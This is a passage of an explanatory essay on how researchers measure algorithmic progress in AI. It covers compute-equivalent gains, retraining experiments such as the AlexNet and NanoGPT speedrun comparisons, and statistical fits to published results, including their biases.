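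Effective compute avoids part of this difficulty. Stretching the score scale leaves equal scores equal, so it doesn't change the compute needed to match a model. The choice of test still matters, and the order can too. The order matters in the table because the new method is worth 2.5 times the compute at the small budget and 5 times at the large one. If it were worth 5 times at both, compute's share would be 59 percent in either order.

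### The gain as a function of compute

Gundlach and colleagues treat the compute-equivalent gain as a function of compute, f(C). If the old method uses compute C, the new method needs only C/f(C) to perform equally well. A single figure for the gain is the value of this function at one level of compute.

Scaling laws show when the function is constant. Suppose each method's loss follows a power law in compute:

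old method: L = E + A/C^a

new method: L = E + B/C^b

Here E is the loss that no amount of compute can remove, which we take to be the same for both methods. A and B set how much removable loss each method has at a given scale, and the exponents a and b set how quickly compute reduces it. To find the gain, let C′ be the compute with which the new method matches the old method at C. Then

A/C^a = B/C′^b

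Solving for C′ and dividing C by it gives

f(C) = C/C′ = (A/B)^(1/b) × C^(1 − a/b)

If the exponents are equal, 1 − a/b is zero, so C drops out and the gain is (A/B)^(1/a) at every scale. On a graph with logarithmic axes, the removable losses form two parallel lines. A small improvement in loss can correspond to a large saving in compute. With an exponent of 0.15, roughly what Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law implies, cutting the removable loss by 10 percent is equivalent to about doubling compute.

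If the new method has the larger exponent, the lines spread apart and the gain grows with compute. Gundlach and colleagues trained small LSTMs and transformers. The LSTM, a common architecture for language models before 2017, processes text one token at a time. The transformer, which has largely replaced it, relates the tokens in a passage directly to one another. The fitted exponents were 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for a modern transformer, so f(C) grows in proportion to C^0.28, and the gain nearly doubles each time the LSTM's compute rises tenfold.

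The lines also cross somewhere, and below that point the method with the larger exponent is worse. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that ordinary algorithms can behave the same way. An algorithm whose running time grows in proportion to input size may have so much fixed overhead that, until the input is large enough, it is slower than one whose running time grows with the square of input size.

A gain can depend on compute without following a simple power law. *Algorithmic progress in language models* calculates how much developers gained by dividing compute between parameters and tokens as Hoffmann and colleagues recommended, rather than as Kaplan and colleagues had. The gain was a factor of 1.75 for models on the scale of GPT-2 and a factor of 4 for models on the scale of PaLM, which has 540 billion parameters. Kaplan and colleagues' advice was nearly right for small models, but the loss from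 following it grew with scale.

### Matching the new model, or scaling it down

When the gain varies with compute, researchers have to decide where to measure it. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with made-up figures for an AI company. In 2025 the company trains its best model with 10²⁵ FLOP. In 2026 it trains a better one with improved algorithms and 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

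To measure the improvement in its algorithms, the company could look at the 2026 model and ask how much compute the 2025 algorithms would have needed to match it. Suppose the 2025 scaling curve gives 10²⁶ FLOP. The gain is

10²⁶ / (3 × 10²⁵) ≈ 3.3

Alternatively, the company could train a smaller model with the 2026 algorithms and only the 2025 budget of 10²⁵ FLOP. Suppose the 2025 algorithms would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match this smaller model. The gain is then

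(2.5 × 10²⁵) / 10²⁵ = 2.5

Both figures describe the same algorithms and correspond to the two orders in the earlier example. Effective compute, measured as the compute the 2025 algorithms would have needed, rose tenfold, from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP. If compute comes first, it contributes a factor of 3 and the algorithms contribute 3.3. If the algorithms come first, they contribute 2.5 and the extra compute contributes 4, because tripling the budget is worth more with better algorithms. Compute's share of the growth in log effective compute is 48 percent in the first order and 60 percent in the second, so which factor contributes more depends on the order. Compute's Shapley share, the average of the two, is 54 percent.

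A company could also measure the gain by how little compute the 2026 algorithms need to match the 2025 model. If both sets of algorithms follow power laws that pass through Davidson's figures, that amount is about 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a gain of only 2.1. The three results, 2.1, 2.5 and 3.3, are values of the same function at different points.

The right figure depends on the question. The 3.3 measures how much extra compute the company would have needed to build its 2026 model without the new algorithms, while the 2.5 measures how much the new algorithms would have helped if its budget had stayed the same. Davidson prefers the fixed-budget calculation for judging whether AI systems could rapidly improve their own software without more hardware.

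### The choice of baseline

The gain also depends on which older method serves as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues show this with a sequence of mixture-of-experts transformers that use the same method but increasing amounts of compute.

Compared with LSTMs, these models become about 63 percent more compute-efficient each year. Transformers make better use of extra compute than LSTMs do, so the gap widens as compute budgets grow. Compared with dense transformers, in which every token uses the whole network, the same models are always twice as efficient, so their annual improvement is 0 percent.

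The choice of baseline changes both the total gain and each factor's share of it. Gundlach and colleagues cite growth of 4.1 times a year in the compute used for notable models. With LSTMs as the baseline, effective compute would grow by 4.1 × 1.63, or about 6.7 times a year, and software would account for about a quarter of that growth on a logarithmic scale. With dense transformers as the baseline, effective compute would grow 4.1 times a year, and software would account for none of that growth.

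The 0 percent is partly an assumption, because Gundlach and colleagues took the constant factor of 2 from earlier research and didn't test mixture-of-experts themselves. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies in which mixture-of-experts' advantage over dense transformers grows with compute. One estimates a gain of 7× at 10²² FLOP and the other 20× at 10²⁰ FLOP. The estimates differ widely, but if either study is right that the advantage grows, the sequence would also show some annual improvement over dense transformers.

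That doesn't remove the baseline problem, because any method shows zero improvement when compared with itself. A 63 percent annual gain over LSTMs could therefore continue for years without anyone finding a better method than today's, and it would matter little to a developer who didn't plan to use an LSTM.

This problem especially affects long-run estimates, because they compare today's models with methods that developers abandoned years ago. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* notes that a large measured gain may come from scaling up a few old innovations rather than from finding many new ones. An analyst who uses an old baseline attributes the growing advantage of those innovations to software, while one who uses a recent baseline attributes the same improvement to compute.

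Developers can reduce the problem by comparing each model with its immediate predecessor. Davidson thinks AI companies probably measure their progress every few months. In his example, the two ways of measuring a year's progress differ by a factor of 1.33. If compute and algorithms improved steadily and the company compared models every quarter, the total discrepancy over the year would be only about 7 percent.

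A company that makes frequent comparisons still needs scaling curves to know how its previous algorithms would perform with more compute and how its new ones perform with less. Davidson urges AI companies to publish this data.

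## Retraining to a fixed target

The simplest way to collect some of this evidence is to retrain. A researcher trains newer models on the same data as an old model until they match its performance, then compares the compute used. With data and performance fixed, any saving has to come from better methods. This comparison gave the gain of 2.1 in Davidson's example. That figure is the cheapest of his three to measure, because the new runs usually cost less than the old one.

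### AlexNet's accuracy for less compute

Hernandez and Brown applied this design to image recognition. They used ImageNet, whose training set has 1.28 million labeled photographs, and took their target from AlexNet, the 2012 network that set off the current wave of interest in neural networks. When they retrained AlexNet, the correct label was among its five best guesses for 79.1 percent of test images. They then worked out how much compute 15 later networks needed to do as well, mostly by training them with public code. They calculated compute as

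operations per image × images per pass × passes needed to reach the target

The number of images is the same for every network, so the other two terms determine the result. These are the networks that set a new record for efficiency:

| Network | Passes over the data | Operations per image (billions) | Compute saving over AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (2012) | 90 | 0.77 | 1× |
| GoogLeNet (2014) | 8 | 2.00 | 4.3× |
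| MobileNet v1 (2017) | 11 | 0.57 | 11× |
| ShuffleNet v1 (2017) | 24 | 0.14 | 21× |
| ShuffleNet v2 (2018) | 20 | 0.14 | 25× |
| EfficientNet-b0 (2019) | 4 | 0.39 | 44× |

The compute needed to match AlexNet's accuracy fell 44-fold in seven years, halving every 16 months. Over the same period, Moore's law would have made chips about 11 times more efficient. GoogLeNet used more operations per image than AlexNet but reached the target in far fewer passes over the training data. ShuffleNet got most of its saving from using fewer operations per image.

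The experiment shows how much compute each network saved, but not which components were responsible. Hernandez and Brown credit several ideas, including residual connections (shortcuts that let signals skip layers), sparser connections, and automated searches for good designs. They ran only a few ablations, so this list is mostly informed judgment. They did measure the effect of size, and found that shrinking a 2015 network called ResNet-50 to suit the easier target made it 2.1 times as efficient.

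The 44× estimate is sensitive to training choices. AlexNet reached 78.8 percent accuracy after 62 passes through the training data and needed another 28 to gain the last 0.3 points. If its developers had stopped at 62, the measured gain would have been 30×. Hernandez and Brown smoothed the learning-rate schedule, which controls the size of parameter updates, for every network except AlexNet. This often raised the measured efficiency by a factor of 2 to 4. Other choices probably made the estimate too low, since nobody had tuned the newer networks to reach 79.1 percent quickly.

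An easy target can also make a better network look worse. VGG-11, from 2014, ended up almost 10 points more accurate than AlexNet but needed 38 percent more compute to reach AlexNet's accuracy. Hernandez and Brown tried a harder target, ResNet-50's 92.9 percent accuracy, and found a similar halving time of 17 months. But they tested only two targets, and Erdil and Besiroglu's later statistical estimates varied much more with the threshold.

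Hernandez and Brown then multiplied the 25-fold gain through 2018 by the 300,000-fold growth in the compute of the largest training runs. This gave a 7.5-million-fold rise in effective compute, an estimate they called speculative. The calculation assumes that a gain measured at AlexNet's scale also holds for vastly larger runs.

### A 1989 digit recognizer

In 2022 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy reversed the design by keeping the network and its data roughly fixed and measuring how far modern methods could lower the error. He chose a network that Yann LeCun and colleagues built in 1989 to read handwritten zip code digits. It had 9,760 parameters and learned from 7,291 small images. Training it took three days on a 1989 workstation and 90 seconds on Karpathy's laptop.

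Karpathy couldn't get the original images, so he made a substitute from MNIST, a later collection of digits. His copy of the network misread 4.09 percent of the 2,007 test digits, compared with 5.00 percent in the 1989 paper. Then he added modern methods, each on top of the last:

- A modern loss function eliminated the errors on the training images, but the test error rose slightly to 4.38 percent. That is five more mistakes, which could easily be chance.
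- A newer optimizer, AdamW, lowered the test error to 3.59 percent.
- Randomly shifting the training images by up to a pixel lowered it to 2.19 percent.
- Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, lowered it to 1.59 percent. Karpathy changed the units' response function in the same step.

Modern methods cut mistakes from 82 to 32, or by about 60 percent. Training took nearly four times as long, because Karpathy raised the number of passes from 23 to 80. The original network improved little when he gave it more passes, so the extra compute can't explain the gain by itself.

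MNIST contains many more digits than LeCun had, so Karpathy could also test the effect of more data. This gave him a result for every combination of old and new methods with less and more data:

| Test error | 7,291 digits | 50,000 digits |
|---|---|---|
| 1989 method | 4.09% | 2.74% |
| Modern methods | 1.59% | 1.25% |

The total improvement is 2.84 percentage points. If we add the modern methods first, they contribute 2.50 points and the data 0.34. If we add the data first, it contributes 1.35 points and the methods 1.49. Averaged over the two orders (the Shapley value), the methods account for 70 percent of the improvement.

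In the previous section's invented example, compute and the new method together produced a larger gain than the sum of their separate gains. Here the combined gain is smaller than the sum, probably because the two factors have partly overlapping effects. Random shifts and dropout keep the network from memorizing its training images, and so does having more images.

Compute isn't constant in this table either. With 50,000 digits and 100 passes, the 1989 method processed about 30 times as many images as in the first run. The 1.35 points credited to data therefore include any gain from the additional training.

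Karpathy didn't vary the size of the network. He expected that any further large gain would need a bigger network, and that a researcher sent back to 1989 with modern knowledge would soon be limited by the computers of the time. Some later inventions wouldn't have helped at this size. He tried a tiny transformer with about as many parameters, and it did worse than LeCun's convolutional network, an older type of design.

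### The NanoGPT speedrun

The current version of the fixed-target experiment is a public contest in training language models. In *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, 2024), contestants try to reach a loss of 3.28 on held-out text from FineWeb, a public collection of web pages, as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. They can change almost anything except the streams of training and test tokens. They must also submit enough runs to show that they didn't reach the target by luck.

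The target comes from Karpathy's reproduction of the smallest GPT-2 model, which has 124 million parameters. That run took 45 minutes and used 10 billion tokens.

| Date | Record | Speedup since the start | Main changes since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 45 minutes | 1× | Karpathy's baseline |
| October 2024 | 12.0 minutes | 3.8× | Muon optimizer, updated architecture |
| January 2025 | 2.99 minutes | 15× | Attention limited to nearby tokens, shortcuts between layers |
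| March 2026 | 1.43 minutes | 31× | Dozens of small changes to architecture, optimizer and code |
| By October 2026 | 39.9 seconds | 68× | 8-bit arithmetic in more of the network, fewer layers, a large table of short token sequences |
| October 28, 2026 | 6.7 seconds | 403× | Hints from a much larger lookup table |

Muon, the contest's best-known invention, evens out each update so that the update changes a layer about equally in every direction. It cut the record from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes when it first appeared, and developers have since used it in large models such as Kimi K2.

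Most of the early progress came from adopting existing techniques. The evaluation group METR (2026) classified the 77 records set through March 2026 and found that techniques taken directly from earlier papers and software accounted for 6.7× of the 31× speedup. Adapted techniques accounted for another 3.0×, and ideas that originated in the contest for only 1.6×. The 31-fold gain in 22 months therefore overstates the normal pace of research. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, an essay by the same team as *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, spreads the gain over the years since GPT-2's release in 2019 and gets about 1.6× a year. That is close to the rate implied by the team's tests of individual components at a similar scale.

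*N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) describes the latest record, which uses a lookup table of the tokens that most often follow each short sequence in 37 billion tokens of FineWeb. The model receives the most common continuations as hints and learns how much weight to give them. On some passages that appear only one to five times in those 37 billion tokens, the loss is between 0.03 and 0.19, compared with 3.4 to 4.6 for a model without hints. Most of the overall gain, however, comes from more ordinary phrases.

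The table doesn't fully meet the condition that the data stay fixed. Brunborg notes that the model most likely never trains on those rare passages, so the hints give it access to text that earlier record holders didn't use. Part of this gain therefore counts as data under the rule of asking what another developer would need to get the same benefit. Building the table only from the tokens the model trains on would show how large that part is.

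### Fewer operations or faster chips

The speedrun measures time, while most research on algorithmic progress counts operations. A contestant can reduce the time by using fewer operations or by running them faster on the same chips. By early 2025, the record run used 0.73 billion tokens, down from 10 billion. For a model of constant size, the 6ND rule implies a 13.7-fold reduction in operations. The time had fallen 15-fold, which leaves a factor of about 1.1 for faster use of the chips.

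*Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* arrives at the same 1.1× for the contest through early 2026. This is hard to reconcile with the contest's records. Upgrades to PyTorch, the software library that runs the training, by themselves made the runs about 12 percent faster without changing what the model computes. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* attributes roughly 19 seconds of savings to machine learning ideas and 9 to engineering, such as a faster way of computing attention. Other changes may have made the chips less productive and canceled some of these gains. The essay's operation counts could also be somewhat off, since its author had AI models estimate them.

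The engineering gains were small partly because Karpathy's 2024 code was already fast. Estimates of the gains before then disagree widely. The essay compares the cost of training the largest GPT-2 model in 2019 with the cost of Karpathy's reproduction in 2024. After allowing for cheaper chips and fewer operations, it attributes a factor of a little over 2 to better use of the chips, though its inputs are so uncertain that the true gain could be negligible. METR cites Parker Whitfill's estimate that training to GPT-2's level became 707 times faster on fixed hardware between 2019 and 2026. He estimates that the number of operations needed fell by a factor of only 1.6 to 1.7 a year, so better use of the chips must have contributed a factor of roughly 20.

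Changes in dollar cost have even more causes. Hernandez and Brown mention DAWNBench, a contest in which the cost of training to ResNet-50's accuracy fell from $2,323 to $12.60 in less than a year. That 184-fold drop came partly from cheaper cloud computing and better use of the chips, so they preferred to count operations.

At 6.7 seconds, training time is becoming a poor measure of compute. Loading data and preparing the chips take up a larger share of a short run, and Brunborg builds the lookup table on ordinary processors that had been mostly idle. A separate track of the contest counts training steps, so faster chips don't help. In Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, the best of 18 AI models working autonomously on that track reduced the count to 2,726 steps, closing 82 percent of the gap to the human record. But compute per step can vary, because one optimizer may do more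 work than another.

### What carries over to larger models

The speedrun's great strength is that anyone with eight H100s can check a record, because the code is public. Requiring every run to use the same text removes the largest confounder in comparisons between released models, but it also excludes some real progress. One contestant beat the record at the time with a better tokenizer, but Jordan didn't count the run because it changed the tokens. The rule also excludes improvements in the training text, which have probably been large since GPT-2.

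A fixed test set also rewards tricks that are useful only for that test. One 2026 record saved a quarter of a second by ruling out impossible continuations during testing, without improving the training. METR adds that the records include only the ideas that worked, so it is hard to tell from them how much effort each gain took.

The evidence on whether these gains hold in larger models is mixed. Jordan expects some of the methods to fail at larger sizes, particularly those that impose extra structure on the network. In October 2024, he applied the speedrun's methods to a model with 1.5 billion parameters. It matched GPT-2 of that size on HellaSwag, the common-sense test, for $233, 2.5× less than the $576 of Karpathy's baseline. By then, the small model's record had improved by about 3.5×. The targets differ, so the two numbers aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that much of the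 gain survived a twelvefold increase in size, though they are little evidence about models hundreds of times larger still.

The remaining problem, which more careful experiments would not fix, is that the old method must be able to reach the target. Hernandez and Brown measure progress from AlexNet onward, so they leave out the gain from AlexNet itself, although earlier methods might have needed enormous amounts of compute to match it. They guess that DQN, a 2013 system that learned to play Atari games, could easily have needed 1,000 times more compute than AlphaGo to play Go equally well. Nobody is likely to pay for that training run, and for such cases they suggest extrapolating from the old method's scaling law.

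## Statistical models fitted to published training results

Researchers can avoid retraining old methods by using results that developers have already published. They take a scaling law, add a term for improvement over time, and fit the combined formula to as many models as they can find. They can then use the formula to estimate results that nobody has measured, such as how well a 2012 method would do with a 2023 compute budget.

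The simplest formula of this kind is

L = A × C^(−a) × e^(−gt)

where L is the loss, C is training compute and t is the number of years since a starting date. The exponent a sets how quickly the loss falls as compute grows, and g sets how quickly it falls from one year to the next at constant compute. Models from the same year with different compute budgets help to determine a. The fit then attributes to g whatever improvement over the years the growth in compute doesn't explain.

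Suppose doubling compute cuts the loss by 7 percent, and a model trained a year later with the same compute also has a 7 percent lower loss. That year of progress is equivalent to doubling compute. More generally, if loss is proportional to C^(-a), where C is compute, and falls at a continuous rate g per year when compute is fixed, a year of progress is equivalent to multiplying compute by e^(g/a). If the estimate of a is too low, the estimated progress is therefore too high, even when g is right.

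The two main studies call this time trend algorithmic progress, although it also includes better training data.

### Image recognition

Erdil and Besiroglu fitted such a formula to 124 networks tested on ImageNet. They used results from the original papers and left out later re-implementations, so each method appears at the scale its developers chose. This is fairer to methods that need a lot of compute than retraining them to reach an easy target.

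Their formula predicts accuracy as the product of two S-shaped curves, one for compute and one for data:

accuracy = σ(c) × σ(d), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

c = α₁ + α_year × t + α_compute × ln(compute)

d = β₁ + β_year × t + β_data × ln(images)

Here t is the number of years since 2012, and compute and the number of training images are relative to AlexNet's. A shortage of either keeps accuracy low. When both curves are close to 1, the error rate is roughly the error from limited compute plus the error from limited data, much as in Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law.

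The fit gave α_year = 0.159 and α_compute = 0.154. A year of progress was therefore equivalent to multiplying compute by e^(0.159/0.154), or about 2.8, so the compute needed for a given accuracy halved about every 8 months. To measure the uncertainty, Erdil and Besiroglu refitted the formula to random resamples of the networks. The average halving time was 8.95 months, with a 95 percent interval from 3.55 to 25.40 months. That interval corresponds to a yearly reduction in the compute needed of between about 1.4-fold and 10-fold.

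Hernandez and Brown found a halving time of 16 months by retraining models. Erdil and Besiroglu think that study's low accuracy target explains part of the difference. They also suggest that their own method captures the effect of faster software libraries. This is less convincing, because both studies mainly count operations, and a faster library doesn't reduce that number.

They then used Shapley values to divide the predicted improvement from one network to another among compute, data and algorithms. BiT-L and ViT-e, in the table below, are large networks trained on much bigger image collections.

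| Comparison | Algorithms | Compute | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet to ResNet-50 | 64.9% | 35.1% | no increase |
| AlexNet to ViT-e | 41.6% | 43.6% | 14.8% |
| ResNeXt-101 to BiT-L | 24.9% | 49.8% | 25.4% |
| ResNeXt-101 to ViT-e | 30.3% | 41.6% | 28.1% |

More data accounts for 12 to 28 percent of the improvement in the comparisons where the training set grew, usually less than either compute or algorithms. Data accounts for none of the improvement between AlexNet and ResNet-50 only because their training sets were the same size.

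The formula uses a network's date, compute and number of images, but not its design. The 64.9 percent therefore estimates average progress over the years between AlexNet and ResNet-50. A worse network with the same date, compute and data would have received the same figure, so it doesn't measure what ResNet-50's own inventions contributed.

The sample of 124 networks is also small for such a flexible formula. Erdil and Besiroglu added a mild assumption that the coefficients are small, because otherwise about 5 percent of the resamples gave unrealistic values for the effect of data. For a similar reason, they assumed a constant rate of progress, so their result is an average rate and isn't evidence that progress was steady.

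### Adapting the method to language models

Ho, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues applied the method to text in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected more than 400 models with results on WikiText-103, WikiText-2 or Penn Treebank, which are standard collections of Wikipedia and newspaper text. For 231 of these, they had the perplexity, publication date, number of parameters and training set size that the formula needs. The models date from 2012 to 2023 and span more than eight orders of magnitude of compute.

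Their starting point is Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law. They replace the actual numbers of parameters and tokens with "effective" numbers that grow over time:

N_eff = N × e^(α′t)

D_eff = D × e^(β′t)

L = E + A/N_eff^α + B/D_eff^β

So a recent model with a billion parameters should perform like an older model with more than a billion, and likewise for data. Written out, the parameter term is

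A/N^α × e^(−α_year × t), where α_year = α × α′

The fit estimates α and α_year. Dividing α_year by α gives α′, the yearly growth rate of effective parameters. The same calculation for the data term gives the yearly growth rate of effective data.

Ho and colleagues compared about 90 versions of this formula. They fitted each version to all the models except one, predicted the omitted model's result, and repeated this for every model. Their preferred version has separate values of A and B for each of the three text collections but the same exponents and rates of progress. It explained about 91 percent of the variation in the omitted results.

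Versions in which the exponents change over time did nearly as well, at 88 to 91 percent, so these data can't show whether the gain is the same at every scale, as the preferred version implies. The answer matters a great deal for the largest models.

### From coefficients to a halving time

The March 2024 version of the paper gives these coefficients, from which the growth rates and doubling times follow:

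| | Parameters | Data |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling exponent (α or β) | 0.068 | 0.040 |
| Yearly trend (α_year or β_year) | 0.004 | 0.036 |
| Growth rate, trend divided by exponent | 0.06 a year | 0.90 a year |
| Doubling time, ln 2 divided by growth rate | 11.8 years | 9.2 months |

Compute is approximately 6ND, so the two growth rates add up to the growth rate of effective compute, 0.96 a year. The doubling time is then

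ln 2 / 0.96 = 0.72 years, or about 8.7 months

Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute requirement halves every 8.4 months (the median over 100 resamples), with a 95 percent interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. They also calculated how much doubling compute lowers the loss when developers divide it optimally between parameters and data. Software progress takes 8.6 months to achieve the same reduction, by their estimate.

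The table suggests that nearly all the progress came from better data or better use of data, but this split is fragile. Across resamples, a higher estimate of the yearly trend for parameters tends to come with a lower one for data. Anson Ho later wrote in Epoch AI's newsletter that small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes reversed the split, while the overall rate was much more stable.

The overall rate changed too when the paper appeared at the NeurIPS conference later in 2024:

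| | March 2024 version | Conference version |
|---|---|---|
| Halving time, preferred formula | 8.4 months | 6.1 months |
| Halving time, several formulas combined | 7.8 months | 7.5 months |
| Interval in the abstract | 5 to 14 months (95%) | 2 to 22 months (90%) |
| Gain from the transformer | 7.2× | 9.6× |
| Gain from Hoffmann and colleagues' division of compute | 1.75× to 4× | 1.25× to 1.6× |

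Both abstracts round the halving time to 8 months. According to Ho's newsletter article, the wider interval comes from updated data. A researcher also found a bug in the code, but correcting it barely changed the numbers. The newsletter gives the result as a threefold gain per year, with an interval from 1.5-fold to 64-fold, equivalent to halving times of 22 and 2 months. *Algorithmic progress in language models* expresses skepticism about the fastest rates in that interval.

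The last row of the table affects how much credit is due to one well-known discovery, a better way to divide compute. Epoch AI's summary of the first version equated this discovery with 8 to 16 months of progress. At the revised gains of 1.25× to 1.6×, it would be equivalent to only about 3 to 5 months.

### A 22,000-fold gain that nobody observed

Ho and colleagues estimated a 22,000-fold software gain between 2014 and 2023 by extending the fitted trend, since a compute requirement that halves every 7.5 months falls by about that factor in nine years. They took the million-fold rise in actual compute from earlier research on training runs.

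The 22,000 figure is very sensitive to the halving time because errors compound over the nine years. A halving time of 8.4 months gives about 7,400, and one of 22 months, near the slow end of the interval, gives about 30.

The million-fold figure is also approximate. According to the paper, compute doubled about every six months, which would multiply it by about 260,000 in nine years, but a chart in the conference version shows a factor of 17 million. The difference has little effect on the split between compute and software. With a 22,000-fold software gain, compute accounts for 56 percent of the growth in log effective compute if it grew 260,000-fold, and 62 percent if it grew 17 million-fold.

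Ho and colleagues did not observe a gain of 22,000×, or even 10,000×, anywhere in the data. They say this is unsurprising because early researchers rarely trained models with large amounts of compute, and a gain that large could only be observed if a later model matched one of those models using a tiny fraction of its compute. The 22,000× figure therefore depends on the formula. Ho and colleagues add that their results are not compelling evidence that modern methods could make an extremely small model as good as a much larger old one.

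A more direct check over shorter periods is to find later models that matched a particular older one and compare the compute. The paper's first version gives halving times of 5.9 months for models matching GPT-2, 6.9 months for Gopher and 14.9 months for Megatron-LM, an older relative of Megatron-Turing NLG. The conference version gives 11.7 months for Megatron-LM and 16.6 months for ALiBi. These are slower than the main estimate but within its interval, and each depends on only a handful of models.

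Compute budgets in the sample grow over time, so the effects of compute and time are hard to separate. Gundlach and colleagues, who tried to account for the 22,000-fold figure with experiments, argue that much of the measured trend may come from growth in compute rather than the passage of time.

### How much of the improvement came from scaling

These are some of the Shapley shares of the improvement in predicted perplexity, with an RNN (an early type of network that reads one token at a time) as the oldest baseline:

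| Comparison | More parameters | More data | Better use of parameters | Better use of data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 RNN to 2016 LSTM | 12.7% | 46.5% | 4.9% | 35.9% |
| 2012 RNN to GPT-3 | 48.6% | 32.4% | 2.1% | 16.8% |
| 2018 transformer to GPT-3 | 56.8% | 35.9% | 0.8% | 6.4% |
| 2018 transformer to GPT-2 | 48.7% | 46.3% | 0.6% | 4.3% |

The first two columns add up to between 59 and 95 percent, the source of the paper's often-quoted 60 to 95 percent for "compute scaling." Epoch AI's summary more accurately calls this the share due to increased compute and training data. Between the 2012 RNN and GPT-3, for example, scaling accounts for 81 percent, but two-fifths of that comes from the larger training set.

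As in the study of image recognition, the calculation uses only the dates and sizes of the models named in the first column. It attributes less than 5 percent of the improvement between the 2018 transformer and GPT-2 to software, largely because the two models are only about a year apart. It can't show whether OpenAI made unusually good improvements to its software that year.

The conference version calls the shares illustrative because they rest on a single best fit. It puts the share for scaling between the RNN and GPT-3 at 76 percent instead of 81 percent, a small change compared with the uncertainty in the rate of progress.

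Ho and colleagues had to add a term to their formula to estimate what the transformer contributed. The formula predicted a loss about 5 percent lower for transformers than for other models of the same date, parameter count and dataset size. The fitted loss falls so slowly with scale that, in the conference version of the paper, this reduction is equivalent to using 9.6 times as much compute (90 percent interval 4.3 to 34.5), or to roughly two years of software progress.

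### What else the date can pick up

Ho and colleagues' data end in 2023 and cover only pretraining. Even within those limits, the time trend reflects more than improvements in architectures and optimizers.

Ho and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which researchers added Wikipedia and other high-quality text to the training data of a GPT-3-style model without enlarging the dataset. The model's perplexity on WikiText fell by 32 percent, from 8.27 to 5.59. Measured software progress typically lowers perplexity by about 10 percent a year, so choosing training text that resembled the test had the effect of nearly four years of that progress.

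Ho and colleagues expect this effect to distort only a few models in their sample, such as GPT-2, whose training data excluded Wikipedia. They acknowledge, however, that their formula can't distinguish better data from better use of data.

Changes in how researchers tested models can also look like progress. For instance, splitting words into smaller tokens lowered one older model's perplexity by about 30 percent. Models now also process longer passages, which makes the next token easier to predict. Ho and colleagues roughly estimate that the yearly gain from longer passages was 10 to 60 percent as large as the gain from algorithmic progress.

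The estimate also depends on how data is defined. In the preferred formula, data means the number of tokens in the training set, regardless of how often the model processed them. When Ho and colleagues counted every pass and dropped the roughly 90 models for which they didn't know the number of passes, the halving time fell from 8.4 to 3.5 months, with an interval from 1.4 to 20.9 months. When they kept those models and assumed a single pass, it was 9.1 months. They consider the results broadly consistent because the intervals overlap so much, which is reasonable, but intervals this wide would overlap even if the definition mattered a good deal.

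### When developers choose compute in light of their methods

A larger sample wouldn't necessarily solve the next problem. The formula assumes that every developer's software is equally good at any given date, which rules out some companies having better methods than others. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, shows how this assumption can bias the result. (He is also the researcher who found the bug.)

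To simplify the argument, he considers only the data term and leaves out the irreducible loss. If developers differ, the true relationship is

ln L = ln B − β ln D − β_year × t − βε

where ε measures how far a developer's methods are above or below the average for that date. Researchers don't observe ε, so they fit the same equation without it. This does no harm if ε is unrelated to the size of the dataset. But developers often test their methods on small models first, then decide how much data and compute to use. Their choices may therefore depend on ε.

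An invented example shows what happens. Suppose a tenfold increase in data, with the same methods, lowers the loss by 10 percent. Over some period datasets grow tenfold and the loss falls by 15 percent, so 10 points come from data and 5 from software. (For simplicity, the percentages add.)

Now suppose that, at any given date, developers with ten times as much data tend to have methods that get half as much from each token. Their effective data is only five times as large, so their loss is 7 percent lower instead of 10 percent. The fitted effect of ten times the data is therefore 7 percent, which leaves 8 of the 15 points attributed to software. The estimated software gain is equivalent to about 14 times as much data, while the true gain is equivalent to 3.2 times.

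If the developers with more data instead have methods that are twice as good, their effective data is 20 times as large and their loss is 13 percent lower. The fit leaves only 2 points for software, a gain of about 1.4 times. The error is large in both cases because the fit attributes the wrong number of points to software, then uses the wrong value of data to convert those points into a multiple.

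Whitfill proves that, under mild conditions, estimated progress is too low if better methods tend to be used with more data, and too high if they tend to be used with less. He finds both patterns plausible. The developers with the largest datasets may also have the best researchers and engineers, but a company whose methods already put it in the lead has less need to spend heavily on data.

Whitfill then ran a simulation using the actual dates and dataset sizes from Ho and colleagues' sample, but with invented losses based on a true rate of progress of 45 percent a year. The usual fit gave an average estimate of 16.5 percent when the correlation between data and the quality of methods was 0.5, and 93 percent when it was −0.5. The second figure is close to the 90 percent that Ho and colleagues found for data, so their result could have arisen even if progress was half as fast as they estimated.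 The size of the error depends on how much developers differ, which Whitfill had to assume, and he warns against taking the exact numbers too seriously.

### The gap between 0.04 and 0.37

Whitfill's evidence about the real data is a comparison of two values of the exponent β. He puts it at about 0.37 in experiments that hold the methods fixed, where selection can't bias it. Ho and colleagues' value is 0.04, about a ninth of that. Since the rate of progress is β_year divided by β, replacing 0.04 with 0.37 would make progress about nine times slower. The halving time would rise from 8 months to about six years, and the yearly gain would fall from nearly threefold to about 1.12-fold.

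Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, because the exponents could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues had already noticed the gap and attributed it to model size. About 80 percent of the models with known compute used between 4 × 10¹⁷ and 10²² FLOP. Hoffmann and colleagues' curve is much steeper overall than Kaplan and colleagues', but the two have similar slopes over that range, so it is hard to tell their exponents apart using these data.

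The irreducible loss may be another reason the exponents differ. In Hoffmann and colleagues' law, the exponents apply only to the part of the loss that more parameters or data can remove. Ho and colleagues' preferred formula sets the irreducible loss to zero, so its exponents describe the whole loss, which falls more slowly. If this explains the gap, it probably shrinks β_year as well as β, so their ratio could still be about right.

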